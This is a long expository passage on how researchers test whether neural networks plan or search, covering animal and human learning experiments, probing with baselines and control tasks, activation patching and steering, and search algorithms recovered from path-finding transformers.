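Suppose the tester moves the goal in the two-route maze down two squares. The lower route now takes eight steps and the upper one ten, so the correct first step changes from up to down. A network that stored "go up" gets this wrong, and so does one that uses the rule "move toward the goal", which still leads into the dead end. The network must be tested before it is trained on the new goal, because that training could give it a new heuristic.

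### Devaluing a reward

Psychologists developed this test for animals. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals were averse to the reward. When they were returned to the lever, animals with moderate training pressed less. The lever delivered nothing this time, so they couldn't learn from it that pressing now produced something unpleasant.

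A general loss of appetite could also reduce pressing. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version that controls for this with two levers that deliver different flavours of pellet. After the experimenter devalues one flavour, an animal that predicts what each lever delivers should prefer the other lever, while an animal that has stored only how rewarding each lever was should press both equally. With enough training, animals can stop responding to the devaluation, so the same animal may pass the test early in training and fail it later.

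Researchers call a learner model-based if it uses a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, and model-free if it stores only how much reward its actions have brought. Passing the lever test requires looking only one step ahead.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that changes the value of outcomes a little on every trial. A person first picks one of two options, here called left and right. Left leads to a red screen 70% of the time and to a blue one otherwise, while right does the opposite. The person then picks one of two options on that screen, each with a slowly changing chance of paying money.

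The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose both screens seem to be worth 0.5. Someone picks left, arrives at blue and wins, which raises their estimate for blue to 0.6. A model-based learner multiplies each screen's value by the chance of reaching it:

left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It therefore becomes more likely to pick right, although left has just paid. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat left.

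| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Rare screen, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Usual screen, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare screen, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found both patterns. In the mixed model that fitted best, the median person weighted model-free values at 61% and model-based values at 39%.

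### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues simulated several learners on a simplified version of this task. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Even the simple model-free learner showed some of the pattern in the right-hand column. This learner is more likely to repeat a choice when it already strongly prefers the better option, and choosing that option makes rewards on the usual screen and failures on the rare one more common. Accounting for whether the last choice was correct removed this effect.

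Another imitation passed even the corrected analysis. It consists of four fixed rules:

- After a reward on red, pick left.
- After a reward on blue, pick right.
- After no reward on red, pick right.
- After no reward on blue, pick left.

These rules produce every entry in the right-hand column without predicting where either option leads. They use only the last trial, whereas a model-based learner's choices also reflect earlier trials. But Akam and colleagues built another learner that uses all recent rewards to estimate which screen currently gives more rewards, then picks the option it associates with that screen. It won as often as the model-based learner. The researchers could tell the two learners apart by fitting models of both to the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials.

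They doubt that such habits explain most of the human results, because people usually do only about 200 trials and know how the task works, whereas animals train for much longer. One remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that left begins to lead mostly to blue. A fixed rule that links red to left then fails, but a learner that tracks the transitions can adapt. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task with such reversals.

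### Adapting to a new reward without search

There is a more general way to adapt to a new goal without searching. A successor representation stores, for each state, how often the learner expects to visit every state from then on. *Reward Bases* writes this store as a matrix

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where T contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step, given the learner's usual choices. The identity matrix I counts the present state as one visit, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later visits less weight. If r lists the reward in each state, the value of every state is

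V = Mr

When the rewards change, the learner multiplies the same M by the new r. It doesn't have to trace any routes.

For example, suppose a learner can start at A or B:

```
A → C → X (10 points)
B → D → Y (1 point)
    D → Z (0 points)
```

From D, the learner has always gone to Y. The paths are short, so we can set γ to 1. The row of M for A then contains one visit each to A, C and X, and the row for B one each to B, D and Y. Multiplying by the rewards gives V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 1, so the learner starts at A.

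The experimenter then makes one of three changes, and the learner discovers it by starting from C and D, without returning to A or B. Starting at B is correct after any of the changes. The table gives the values each kind of learner then assigns to A and B.

| Change | Stored values | Successor representation | Search with a one-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y swap rewards | 10 and 1, picks A | 1 and 10, picks B | 1 and 10, picks B |
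| C now leads to Y, and D to X or Z | 10 and 1, picks A | 10 and 1, picks A | 1 and 10, picks B |
| Z now holds 20 points | 10 and 1, picks A | 10 and 1, picks A | 10 and 20, picks B |

The successor representation handles the first change as well as a search does. It fails after the second change because A's row still predicts a visit to X. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues draw the same distinction with mazes in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017). A learner that uses this representation can head for a reward that appears in a familiar maze, but it can't work out a detour when someone blocks a passage.

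The third change matters most for a test of goals because it alters only a reward. The learner should now go from D to Z, but B's row still reflects the learner's old habit of going to Y. So a new goal is a stronger test if it requires different later choices as well as a different first step.

Researchers tried all three kinds of change on people in 2017. In the first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures that led to rewards. They then learned either that the final rewards had swapped or that the middle pictures now led to different endings. They didn't see the beginnings of the sequences during this stage, but afterwards they had to say which beginning they preferred. They adjusted their preferences more, and answered faster, after a change in rewards than after a change in transitions.

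In the second experiment, 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle. The odds that someone switched to the new best first move were about 45% as high after a change in transitions as after a simple change in rewards. They were about 52% as high after a new reward that also required a different choice in a middle room. This last result helps rule out the explanation that people are worse at learning about transitions than about rewards.

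People still switched much more often than when nothing had changed, so a pure successor representation doesn't explain the results either. The researchers favoured an explanation that combines stored predictions with model-based computation. They noted that replaying past experience between choices could have the same effect as planning at the moment of choice.

### Goals the network has practised

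A network trained on many goals may not even need a successor representation. Because its input includes the goal, training can give it a separate habit for each one. The maze has 20 open squares, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of start and goal. A table of 380 first steps covers them all, including the pair with the goal two squares down.

Akam and colleagues note that finding the way from home to work can be a large planning problem, but an experienced commuter may only check whether it is rush hour and take the route that usually works best. Similarly, if a network has practised reaching every square, adapting quickly when the goal moves to a different square is weak evidence that it searches.

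The new goal has to be of a different kind from those used in training. If the training goals were all single squares, the tester could name three squares and ask for the shortest route that visits all of them in any order. The network might simply head for the nearest square first, so the tester should include mazes where that rule gives the wrong first step. It also helps to check separately whether the network can process the request. A language model can take a new kind of goal as input, but a network that accepts only one marked square can't, so its failure wouldn't be evidence that it doesn't search.

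### Moving the cheese inside a network

When a network has no input for setting a new goal, a tester can try to change the goal by editing its activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that was trained to move a mouse to cheese through pictures of mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes moved the mouse to the cheese and sometimes toward the top right corner.

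The network is convolutional, so many of its activations are in grids that correspond roughly to places in the picture. About halfway through, it has 128 of these grids, called channels, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that marked the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and looked at the squares where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

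They then set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in other ways.

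This is good evidence that later layers treat the marked place as a destination, but much weaker evidence of search. The mazes have no loops, so only one path joins any two squares, and the network never has to choose between routes to the cheese. It does have to choose between the cheese and the corner, but the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict that choice even when Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. Distance through walls should not affect a network that compares routes, so this one was probably responding partly to the straight-line distance.

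### Retargeting the search

In his 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that people could control an advanced AI by making this kind of change deliberately. *The pointer resolution problem* breaks the proposal into steps. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to aim for, such as the user's intention, and a search process inside the AI that can take different targets. They would then direct that process at the concept.

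Critics object that the concept may be too fuzzy to serve as a target, and that the AI may contain no such search. They point out that a network limited to 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten and choose the best, but then the result depends mostly on the heuristics that propose the ten. If those heuristics suit only the old goal, changing the target just selects the least bad of ten unsuitable plans.

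The chess program Stockfish illustrates the problem. If someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its procedure for examining moves would still work, but its rules for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Defenders of the proposal reply that a general-purpose search would include methods for producing heuristics for many goals, along with knowledge that depends on the environment rather than the goal.

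So poor performance on a new goal doesn't rule out search. A fairer test is to compare the network with a known search program that has also lost its specialised heuristics.

Successful redirection can also be misleading evidence of search. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's idea, describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a small agent in a toy open-ended environment. The agent seemed to have goal-dependent reflexes that interventions could partly redirect, but it showed no sign of long-range reasoning that could serve a new goal. Researchers have also steered a network that plays Sokoban onto another route, which changes its plan but not its goal.

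### What success on many goals proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that is good enough at reaching many goals must contain information about how its environment works. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent observes the state fully, can get from any state to any other, and faces transition probabilities that never change;
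- the agent's choices are not random, and its input includes the goal;
- the goals include sequences of up to n subgoals, and choices between such sequences;
- for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

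√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. Agents that succeed at longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate information.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't pursue together. For example, it might succeed if an action has a certain outcome more than k times in 100 attempts, or if it has that outcome at most k times, and the agent's first move commits it to one of these goals. If the agent changes its choice when k is about 70, we can infer that the outcome's probability is about 0.7.

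The theorem applies only when n is greater than 1. Richens and colleagues also proved that if all we know about an agent is that it can reach goals achievable with a single action, we may learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though the agents failed completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe the whole state.

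Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, whatever the agent's internal workings, so it also applies to a lookup table with a good action for every combination of history and goal. The proof requires the agent to succeed on only n suitably chosen goals, and a network's training could have included all of them. "World model" here means information that someone can work out from the agent's choices, and that person does the computation needed to extract it.

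The successor representation has the same gap between containing information and using it. If γ is below 1, the sum that defines M equals (I − γT)⁻¹, so anyone who has M can recover the one-step transitions:

T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

The learner itself only multiplies M by r.

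## Finding represented future states and testing that they are used

A probe may read a future state from activations that have no effect on the answer, so a test of internals needs an intervention as well. The steps are:

1. Choose something that a searching network would have to represent, such as the square it will occupy in three steps.
2. Run the network on many problems, record its activations and what it went on to do, and train a probe to predict its later moves from the activations.
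3. Compare the probe's accuracy on new problems with baselines that involve no planning.
4. Change the activations that the probe reads, and check whether the network's answer changes as it would in a search.

Researchers have applied versions of this procedure to networks that play chess and Sokoban.

The future state decoded in step 1 shouldn't be predictable from the network's answer. In the two-route maze, the corridors have no forks, so if the network goes up, its first move determines where it will be three steps later. A probe could predict that square by decoding only the first move. The tester needs mazes with forks further along, and should check how well the first move alone predicts the later square.

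Suppose the network has 512 activations at the chosen layer, written as a list h, and the mazes have 30 possible squares. A linear probe gives each square a score:

s = Ah + b

A is a grid of weights with 30 rows and 512 columns, and b is a list of 30 numbers. The score of square i is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by its weight in row i, plus the i-th number in b. The probe then turns the scores into probabilities:

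P(i) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_30))

Training adjusts the 15,390 numbers in A and b and leaves the network's own weights alone.

### What three baselines rule out

For the raw-input baseline, the tester trains the same kind of probe on the maze itself, written as a list of numbers. If this probe does as well as the one trained on activations, the future square is easy to work out from the maze, and the tester learns little about the network by finding it in the activations. Beating the baseline is also limited evidence, because the baseline only measures what this kind of probe can do by itself. A strong enough program can always compute the route when the whole maze is visible.

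The next baseline is a network of the same design with random weights. Even random layers mix their inputs, so a linear probe can detect combinations such as "a wall here and an opening there" that it couldn't detect from the raw maze alone. If the probe does as well on the random network, training didn't produce the information it reads.

A probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on random labels. Their real task was to tag each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could only learn which word had which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control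 task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the network, because that probe learned random labels almost as well.

The random labels must depend on something that recurs in the test problems. For example, the tester could give each pair of start and goal squares a random label. If every maze had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new mazes, and the control would be too easy to pass.

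The table shows invented scores for a linear probe.

| What the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Square after three steps | 84% |
| Raw maze | Square after three steps | 51% |
| Random network | Square after three steps | 81% |
| Trained network | Random label for each start and goal | 30% |

The probe beats the raw-maze baseline by 33 points and has a selectivity of 54, but it beats the random network by only 3 points, so nearly all of its accuracy is available without training the network. Someone who used only the raw-maze baseline would have missed this and reported that the network had learned to represent its future position.

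Baselines can also conflict in the other direction. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on the second layer of the language model ELMo and 96.3% on an untrained network, which suggests that training added almost nothing. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, so the untrained network's score seems to depend more on recognising individual words.

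Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that learned random word tags with 74.48% accuracy. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. High accuracy on random tags isn't necessarily due to the probe alone, because the tags are easier to memorise when the network represents each word clearly.

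A useful control checks for the particular shortcut that the tester suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would restore its performance when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

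### Predictable futures without plans

A probe can pass these baselines and still not have found a plan. The earlier example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 shows how little a readable future may involve. If the present number is x, the number k steps later is

x + 2k

Adding 6 to b turns a linear probe for x into a probe for the number three steps later, so the second probe can succeed even if the model represents only the current number.

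*Future Lens* was an early attempt to measure how much of a language model's future text a single position contains. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the activations at one token in GPT-J-6B and tried to recover tokens beyond the next one. Their best method inserted the activations into an unrelated run of the model, after a prompt trained to bring out the information. It recovered the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of word pairs.

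Much of this could come from familiar phrases. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New", and "York" is then an easy guess. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its prediction, from 26% at the lowest confidence to 95% at the highest. Pal and colleagues tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Word-pair counts are also a weak raw-input baseline, because the activations can draw on hundreds of earlier tokens.

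Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stronger comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four language models write 2,000 stories, then trained probes to predict whether coming events would change a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. They also trained predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the same text. The probes did better than predictions based on each event type's overall frequency for at least four events ahead, but they beat both of the main text predictors only for the next event. Most of the apparent lookahead could therefore have been predicted by reading the story so far.

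How far ahead a probe can read also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that information about future tokens declined steadily when models generated text from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high when they wrote out paths.

### Preparing for later tokens

Training might put information about later tokens in a language model's activations for two reasons. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first pre-caching, where the model computes something now because it will be useful later. They call the second breadcrumbs, where the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and that information also happens to be useful at later positions.

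Ordinary training allows both. Because attention connects positions, an error at a later position changes the weights partly through the computations at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence, so training improved the computation at each position only for predicting its own next token, though later positions could still read the results. They call this myopic training, and the increase in error over ordinary training measures how much pre-caching helps.

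They first tried it on a task that needs pre-caching. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 0 or 1, and must output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n doesn't help predict yₙ, but it saves work at the next ten positions. With the switch on 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary model's first layer. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, since xₙ and sin(10xₙ) are almost uncorrelated.

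Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training (lower is better). A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and pre-caching accounted for only 0.12 of that, or about 6%. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what models of this size do. The benefit of pre-caching grew with size, but their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters.

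In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. Their version of myopic training blocked more of the training signal, which may explain part of the difference. They also examined features (directions in the activations that stand for particular properties) in the language model Gemma 2. In a linear prediction of tokens up to five places further on, features that mainly affected the next token contributed more than features that mainly affected later tokens. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of what probes like those in *Future Lens* read.

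Neither explanation settles whether a model searches. In the sine task, the model must prepare but has no alternatives to choose between. Conversely, a model may need to search to produce its next token, such as the first node on a path, and myopic training would still encourage that search.

### The claim that models plan whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, made a much broader claim. They recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, and trained probes with one hidden layer to predict six properties of the response:

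- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question
- whether that answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes' predictions of length and number of reasoning steps correlated with the actual values, and their other predictions beat random guessing. The probes also worked to some extent on other data sets for the same task. Dong and colleagues took this as strong evidence that models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt.

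Random guessing is too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. Harder mathematics problems tend to need more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict a longer answer even if the model has not planned one. Dong and colleagues left open whether the representations influence what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. They first trained similar probes, which worked about as well on Llama-3 8B as in the original study. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If those activations determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It switched less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and usually the animal stayed the same.

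The test covered only the last position. The model could still read the rest of the original prompt and may have chosen the animal from there, either in advance or when it reached the word. But the probes had decoded the animal from that last position, so their success was poor evidence that the model used that information. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports the same gap for rhyme. The rhyme could be decoded in many models, but the information at the line break had a causal role in only one.

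### Choosing what to patch

In activation patching, the source is the input that supplies the activations, and the destination is the input whose run receives them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures the effect as

effect = P(r after patching) − P(r before patching)

where r is the right answer for the source and both probabilities come from the destination run. If patching raises the probability of "down" from 0.05 to 0.80, the effect is 0.75.

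The result of activation patching depends on how the two inputs differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. Patching will not detect a component that does the same thing in both runs, however important it is.

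For the maze, the obvious source is the version with a wall above the goal, where the answer is "down". If patching makes the network go down in the original maze, the activations may represent the blocked route, but they may equally represent the answer. A better source has the same wall and also an opening at the end of the corridor on the right:

```
Original       Source
#######        #######
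#.....#        #.....#
#.###.#        #.#####
#S..#G#        #S...G#
#.###.#        #.###.#
#.###.#        #.###.#
#.....#        #.....#
#######        #######
Go up          Go right
```

The tester patches only the activations that seem to represent the upper route. If they encode the answer to the source maze, the network should go right. If they encode that the upper route is blocked, the network should go down, which is not the answer to either maze. The network is very unlikely to output "down" without using the patched information about the route.

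The direction of patching also matters. Inserting activations from a working run into a failing one shows whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction shows whether they are necessary. If a network stores two copies of its route and either is enough, damaging one changes nothing, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components that become active when a researcher disables the usual ones and partly replace their effect.

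Ablation needs no second input, but it is less precise. Setting a component to zero removes everything it contributes, including information about the format of the maze or the position of the walls. It may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, so a wrong answer could be the result of general damage. Replacing the component's activations with their average over many inputs reduces this problem.

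### Random interventions of equal size

When a tester steers along the direction that a probe uses, the network may change its answer simply because the added vector is large. If it was almost undecided between up and down, nearly any disturbance could tip it. The tester should therefore add random vectors of the same length and check that they don't have the same effect. For a steering vector v and a random vector r, the control is

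r × (length of v / length of r)

Jung and colleagues included such a control when they steered one of their models, OLMo, toward or away from events that change relationships. At high strengths, the steering shifted the share of these events in the intended direction but made the stories somewhat worse. It didn't have this effect on Gemma in a smaller trial, although Gemma's probes had scored highest. Even in OLMo, the steering may have encouraged these events as the model wrote them without altering any plan, because it continued at every token.

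A random direction can be too weak a control for a steering test. In a space of 4,096 activations, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it barely changes whatever the network uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds stronger controls, including a vector taken from another task and scaled to the same length as the steering vector. It also tests steering vectors scaled to the natural difference between two prompts' activations. For a maze network, the tester could compare a "route goes left" vector with an equally long vector for the colour of the walls.

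### Evidence about rejected options

Even a clear causal result may show only that a network looked ahead along one line. Hanna and Ameisen count a language model as planning if a representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. This definition excludes cases such as "The capital of Texas is Austin", where an early representation of "Austin" may cause the final word but isn't needed to produce "is". But a model could meet both conditions with a single plan, without comparing it to any other.

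To show search, the tester also needs evidence that the network represented where the moves it rejected would lead, and that this affected its choice. Scores for the rejected first moves aren't enough, because any network that chooses among moves scores each one at the output, and it could compute those scores with heuristics. Probes for rejected routes need the same baselines as probes for the chosen route. They should also cover early layers, since a network may discard a poor route long before it answers.

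Suppose probes on a maze network can read the lengths of the upper and lower routes. The tester can then edit each length separately. The table compares a network that searches with one that follows the upper route first and takes it whenever that route reaches the goal.

| Upper route after editing | Lower route after editing | Network that compares routes | Network that tries the upper route first |
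|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 10 steps | Up | Up |
| Blocked | 10 steps | Down | Down |
| 12 steps | 10 steps | Down | Up |
| 8 steps | 6 steps | Down | Up |
| 12 steps | 14 steps | Up | Up |

Unlike blocking the upper route, shortening the lower route distinguishes the two networks, because it changes only the option that the network had rejected. If the network then switches to the lower route, and equally large random edits don't make it switch, its choice depended partly on the length of the rejected route.

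## Search algorithms recovered from path-finding transformers

Changing the length of a rejected route tests one quantity inside a network, but for a few small transformers, researchers have worked out most of the procedure that turns the input into the answer. A recovered procedure is the strongest kind of evidence about a network's method because researchers can use it to predict what each layer does and where the method should fail.

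### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in binary trees, where each node has at most two children. The input lists the links of a 16-node tree, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Memorized answers can't explain this result, because the network trained on only 150,000 trees and, by the researchers' formula, there are about 2 × 10^20 trees of this size.

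Suppose the path is S → A → B → C → G, with other branches leaving S and A. Each layer has one attention head, and the table shows what each head adds at the last input position, where the network produces its answer.

| Layer | What the attention head does | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent's name to its child's position, and the goal to the last position | G |
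| 2 | Finds the link that ends at G and copies its parent | C |
| 3 | Finds the link that ends at C and copies its parent | B |
| 4 | Finds the link that ends at B and copies its parent | A |
| 5 | Finds the link that ends at A and copies its parent | S |

The climb has reached the root, so the first step is A, and the sixth layer doesn't climb further. The first layer only gathers the links and the goal, so the network can climb at most five links this way.

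A linear probe supported the account of the first layer. At each child's position, it could read both ends of the link perfectly after that layer (an F1 score of 1.00) but hardly at all before it (0.11). For the later layers, Brinkmann and colleagues used a stricter test called causal scrubbing. If layer 3 contributes only the node two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there, however much they differ elsewhere. The researchers swapped outputs between such trees and calculated

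share recovered = (loss after swapping − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

The share was close to 100% for paths of up to five links. Ordinary activation patching can show that an activation matters, but this result also shows that the answer hardly depends on anything else the activation might contain.

However, the algorithm is the same backward tracing that solves star graphs. It is not a search, because each node in a tree has only one parent and the algorithm never has to choose between branches. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a version of the task in which a one-layer transformer writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

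### Partial paths and a fallback rule

For paths with more than five links, the network also climbs from other nodes in the tree, using positions whose contents it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Most of them usually start from one particular node, such as node 6 for position 36. The network selects these starting nodes before it processes the goal, which comes later in the input.

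The last layers can then join the pieces. If the climb from the goal has produced B → C → G and a register token holds A → E → B, the two overlap at B and together give A → E → B → C → G. Researchers have found related planning from both ends in a network that plays Sokoban.

A probe could read the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. When the researchers replaced these tokens' contents with those from another tree, the network's answers didn't change for paths of up to four links, barely changed at five, and changed considerably for longer paths. One would expect this if the network needs the partial paths only when the climb from the goal doesn't cover the whole path.

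The network also has a heuristic for the longest paths. In the last two layers, each link lowers the score of the node it leads to and raises the score of the node it comes from, except that links leaving the current node have no effect. Scores therefore rise for children of the current node that have children of their own, and fall for leaves elsewhere in the tree. For most other nodes, the two effects roughly cancel. As a result, the network favours children that aren't dead ends. This works best on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few branches.

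When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the swaps but left the register tokens and this heuristic intact, the network kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. So the network applies an algorithm to short paths and relies partly on the heuristic for long ones, and nobody could tell this from its 99.7% accuracy. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root, although early observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

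### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In a general graph, several links can lead to the same node, so a path traced back from the goal can fork. The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on such graphs learned a different method, called path merging. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer enlarges this set by merging it with the set stored for a node already in it.

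Take a path of eight links, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I. If every merge is as large as possible, the set stored at A grows like this:

| Layer | Operation | Set stored at A | Reach in links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the link from A to B | A, B | 1 |
| 2 | Merge with B's set (B, C) | A to C | 2 |
| 3 | Merge with C's set (C, D, E) | A to E | 4 |
| 4 | Merge with E's set (E to I) | A to I | 8 |

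The other nodes' sets grow at the same time, so E's set already extends to I when it is merged into A's. A network that added one link per layer would need eight layers. In a six-layer network, the first layer reads the links and the other five can in principle reach 2^5 = 32 links, more than the 20 steps of lookahead possible in a 41-node graph. The method also works in reverse, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it.

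The trained networks' tendency to make smaller merges than they could shortens this reach. For example, if layer 3 merges A's set with B's (B, C, D) instead of C's, A's set ends at D, and the next layer can extend it to H but not to I.

### Rebuilding the computation from attention weights

Brinkmann and colleagues started with a hypothesis about each head and tested it. Saparov and colleagues wanted to reconstruct the computation on each input without having to guess the algorithm first. Their method has five steps:

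1. Run the network on an input and record its activations, attention weights and answer.
2. In the last layer, change the attention weights that feed the answer one at a time, first to zero and then to the largest weight in the same row. If either change lowers the score of the original answer by more than a set amount, mark that weight as important.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and mark weights that affect either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
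4. For each important weight, replace node names in the input with unused ones and erase the positional information of individual tokens. The changes that alter the match between the two positions show what the network uses to connect them.
5. Work forward from the first layer. Keep an attention operation only if the information it uses has already reached both positions and a chain of such operations leads from it to the answer.

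Step 2 includes raising the weights because a position sometimes attends to every position except one, and the exception carries the information.

For example, suppose an operation in layer 3 copies information from C's position to A's, and renaming C disrupts the operation. If an earlier layer had already added C to A's set, the operation is consistent with path merging.

The researchers applied the method to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each amount of lookahead. They counted an input as explained if information about every node on the path reached the last position through an unbroken chain of merges. Path merging explained almost all the inputs in the trained networks, and the method didn't find path merging in an untrained network.

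The analysis discards operations that don't fit the algorithm, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may contribute to some answers. Their criterion also doesn't cover how the network uses the sets to name one neighbour. An untrained network is an easy control, but a network known to solve the task by another method would be a better check.

The method is also practical only for small networks, because it has to test every attention weight for each input. A six-layer network with 128 input tokens and one head per layer has 6 × 128² = 98,304 attention weights.

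### What a search theorem guarantees

Theorists have also worked out how much search a transformer can do with a given number of layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Their transformer writes down every move, including the moves back.

They proved that two layers are enough for ordinary depth-first search. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can also check before each move whether the goal is close. Its lookahead is

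L = 1 + 2^(k − 3)

which gives 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The construction gets this growth by doubling the stored reach in each additional layer, much as path merging does. At each node, the transformer follows this rule:

1. If any unvisited next nodes are within L − 1 links of the goal, go to the first of them in a fixed order.
2. Otherwise, go to the first unvisited next node.
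3. If there is none, go back to the previous node.

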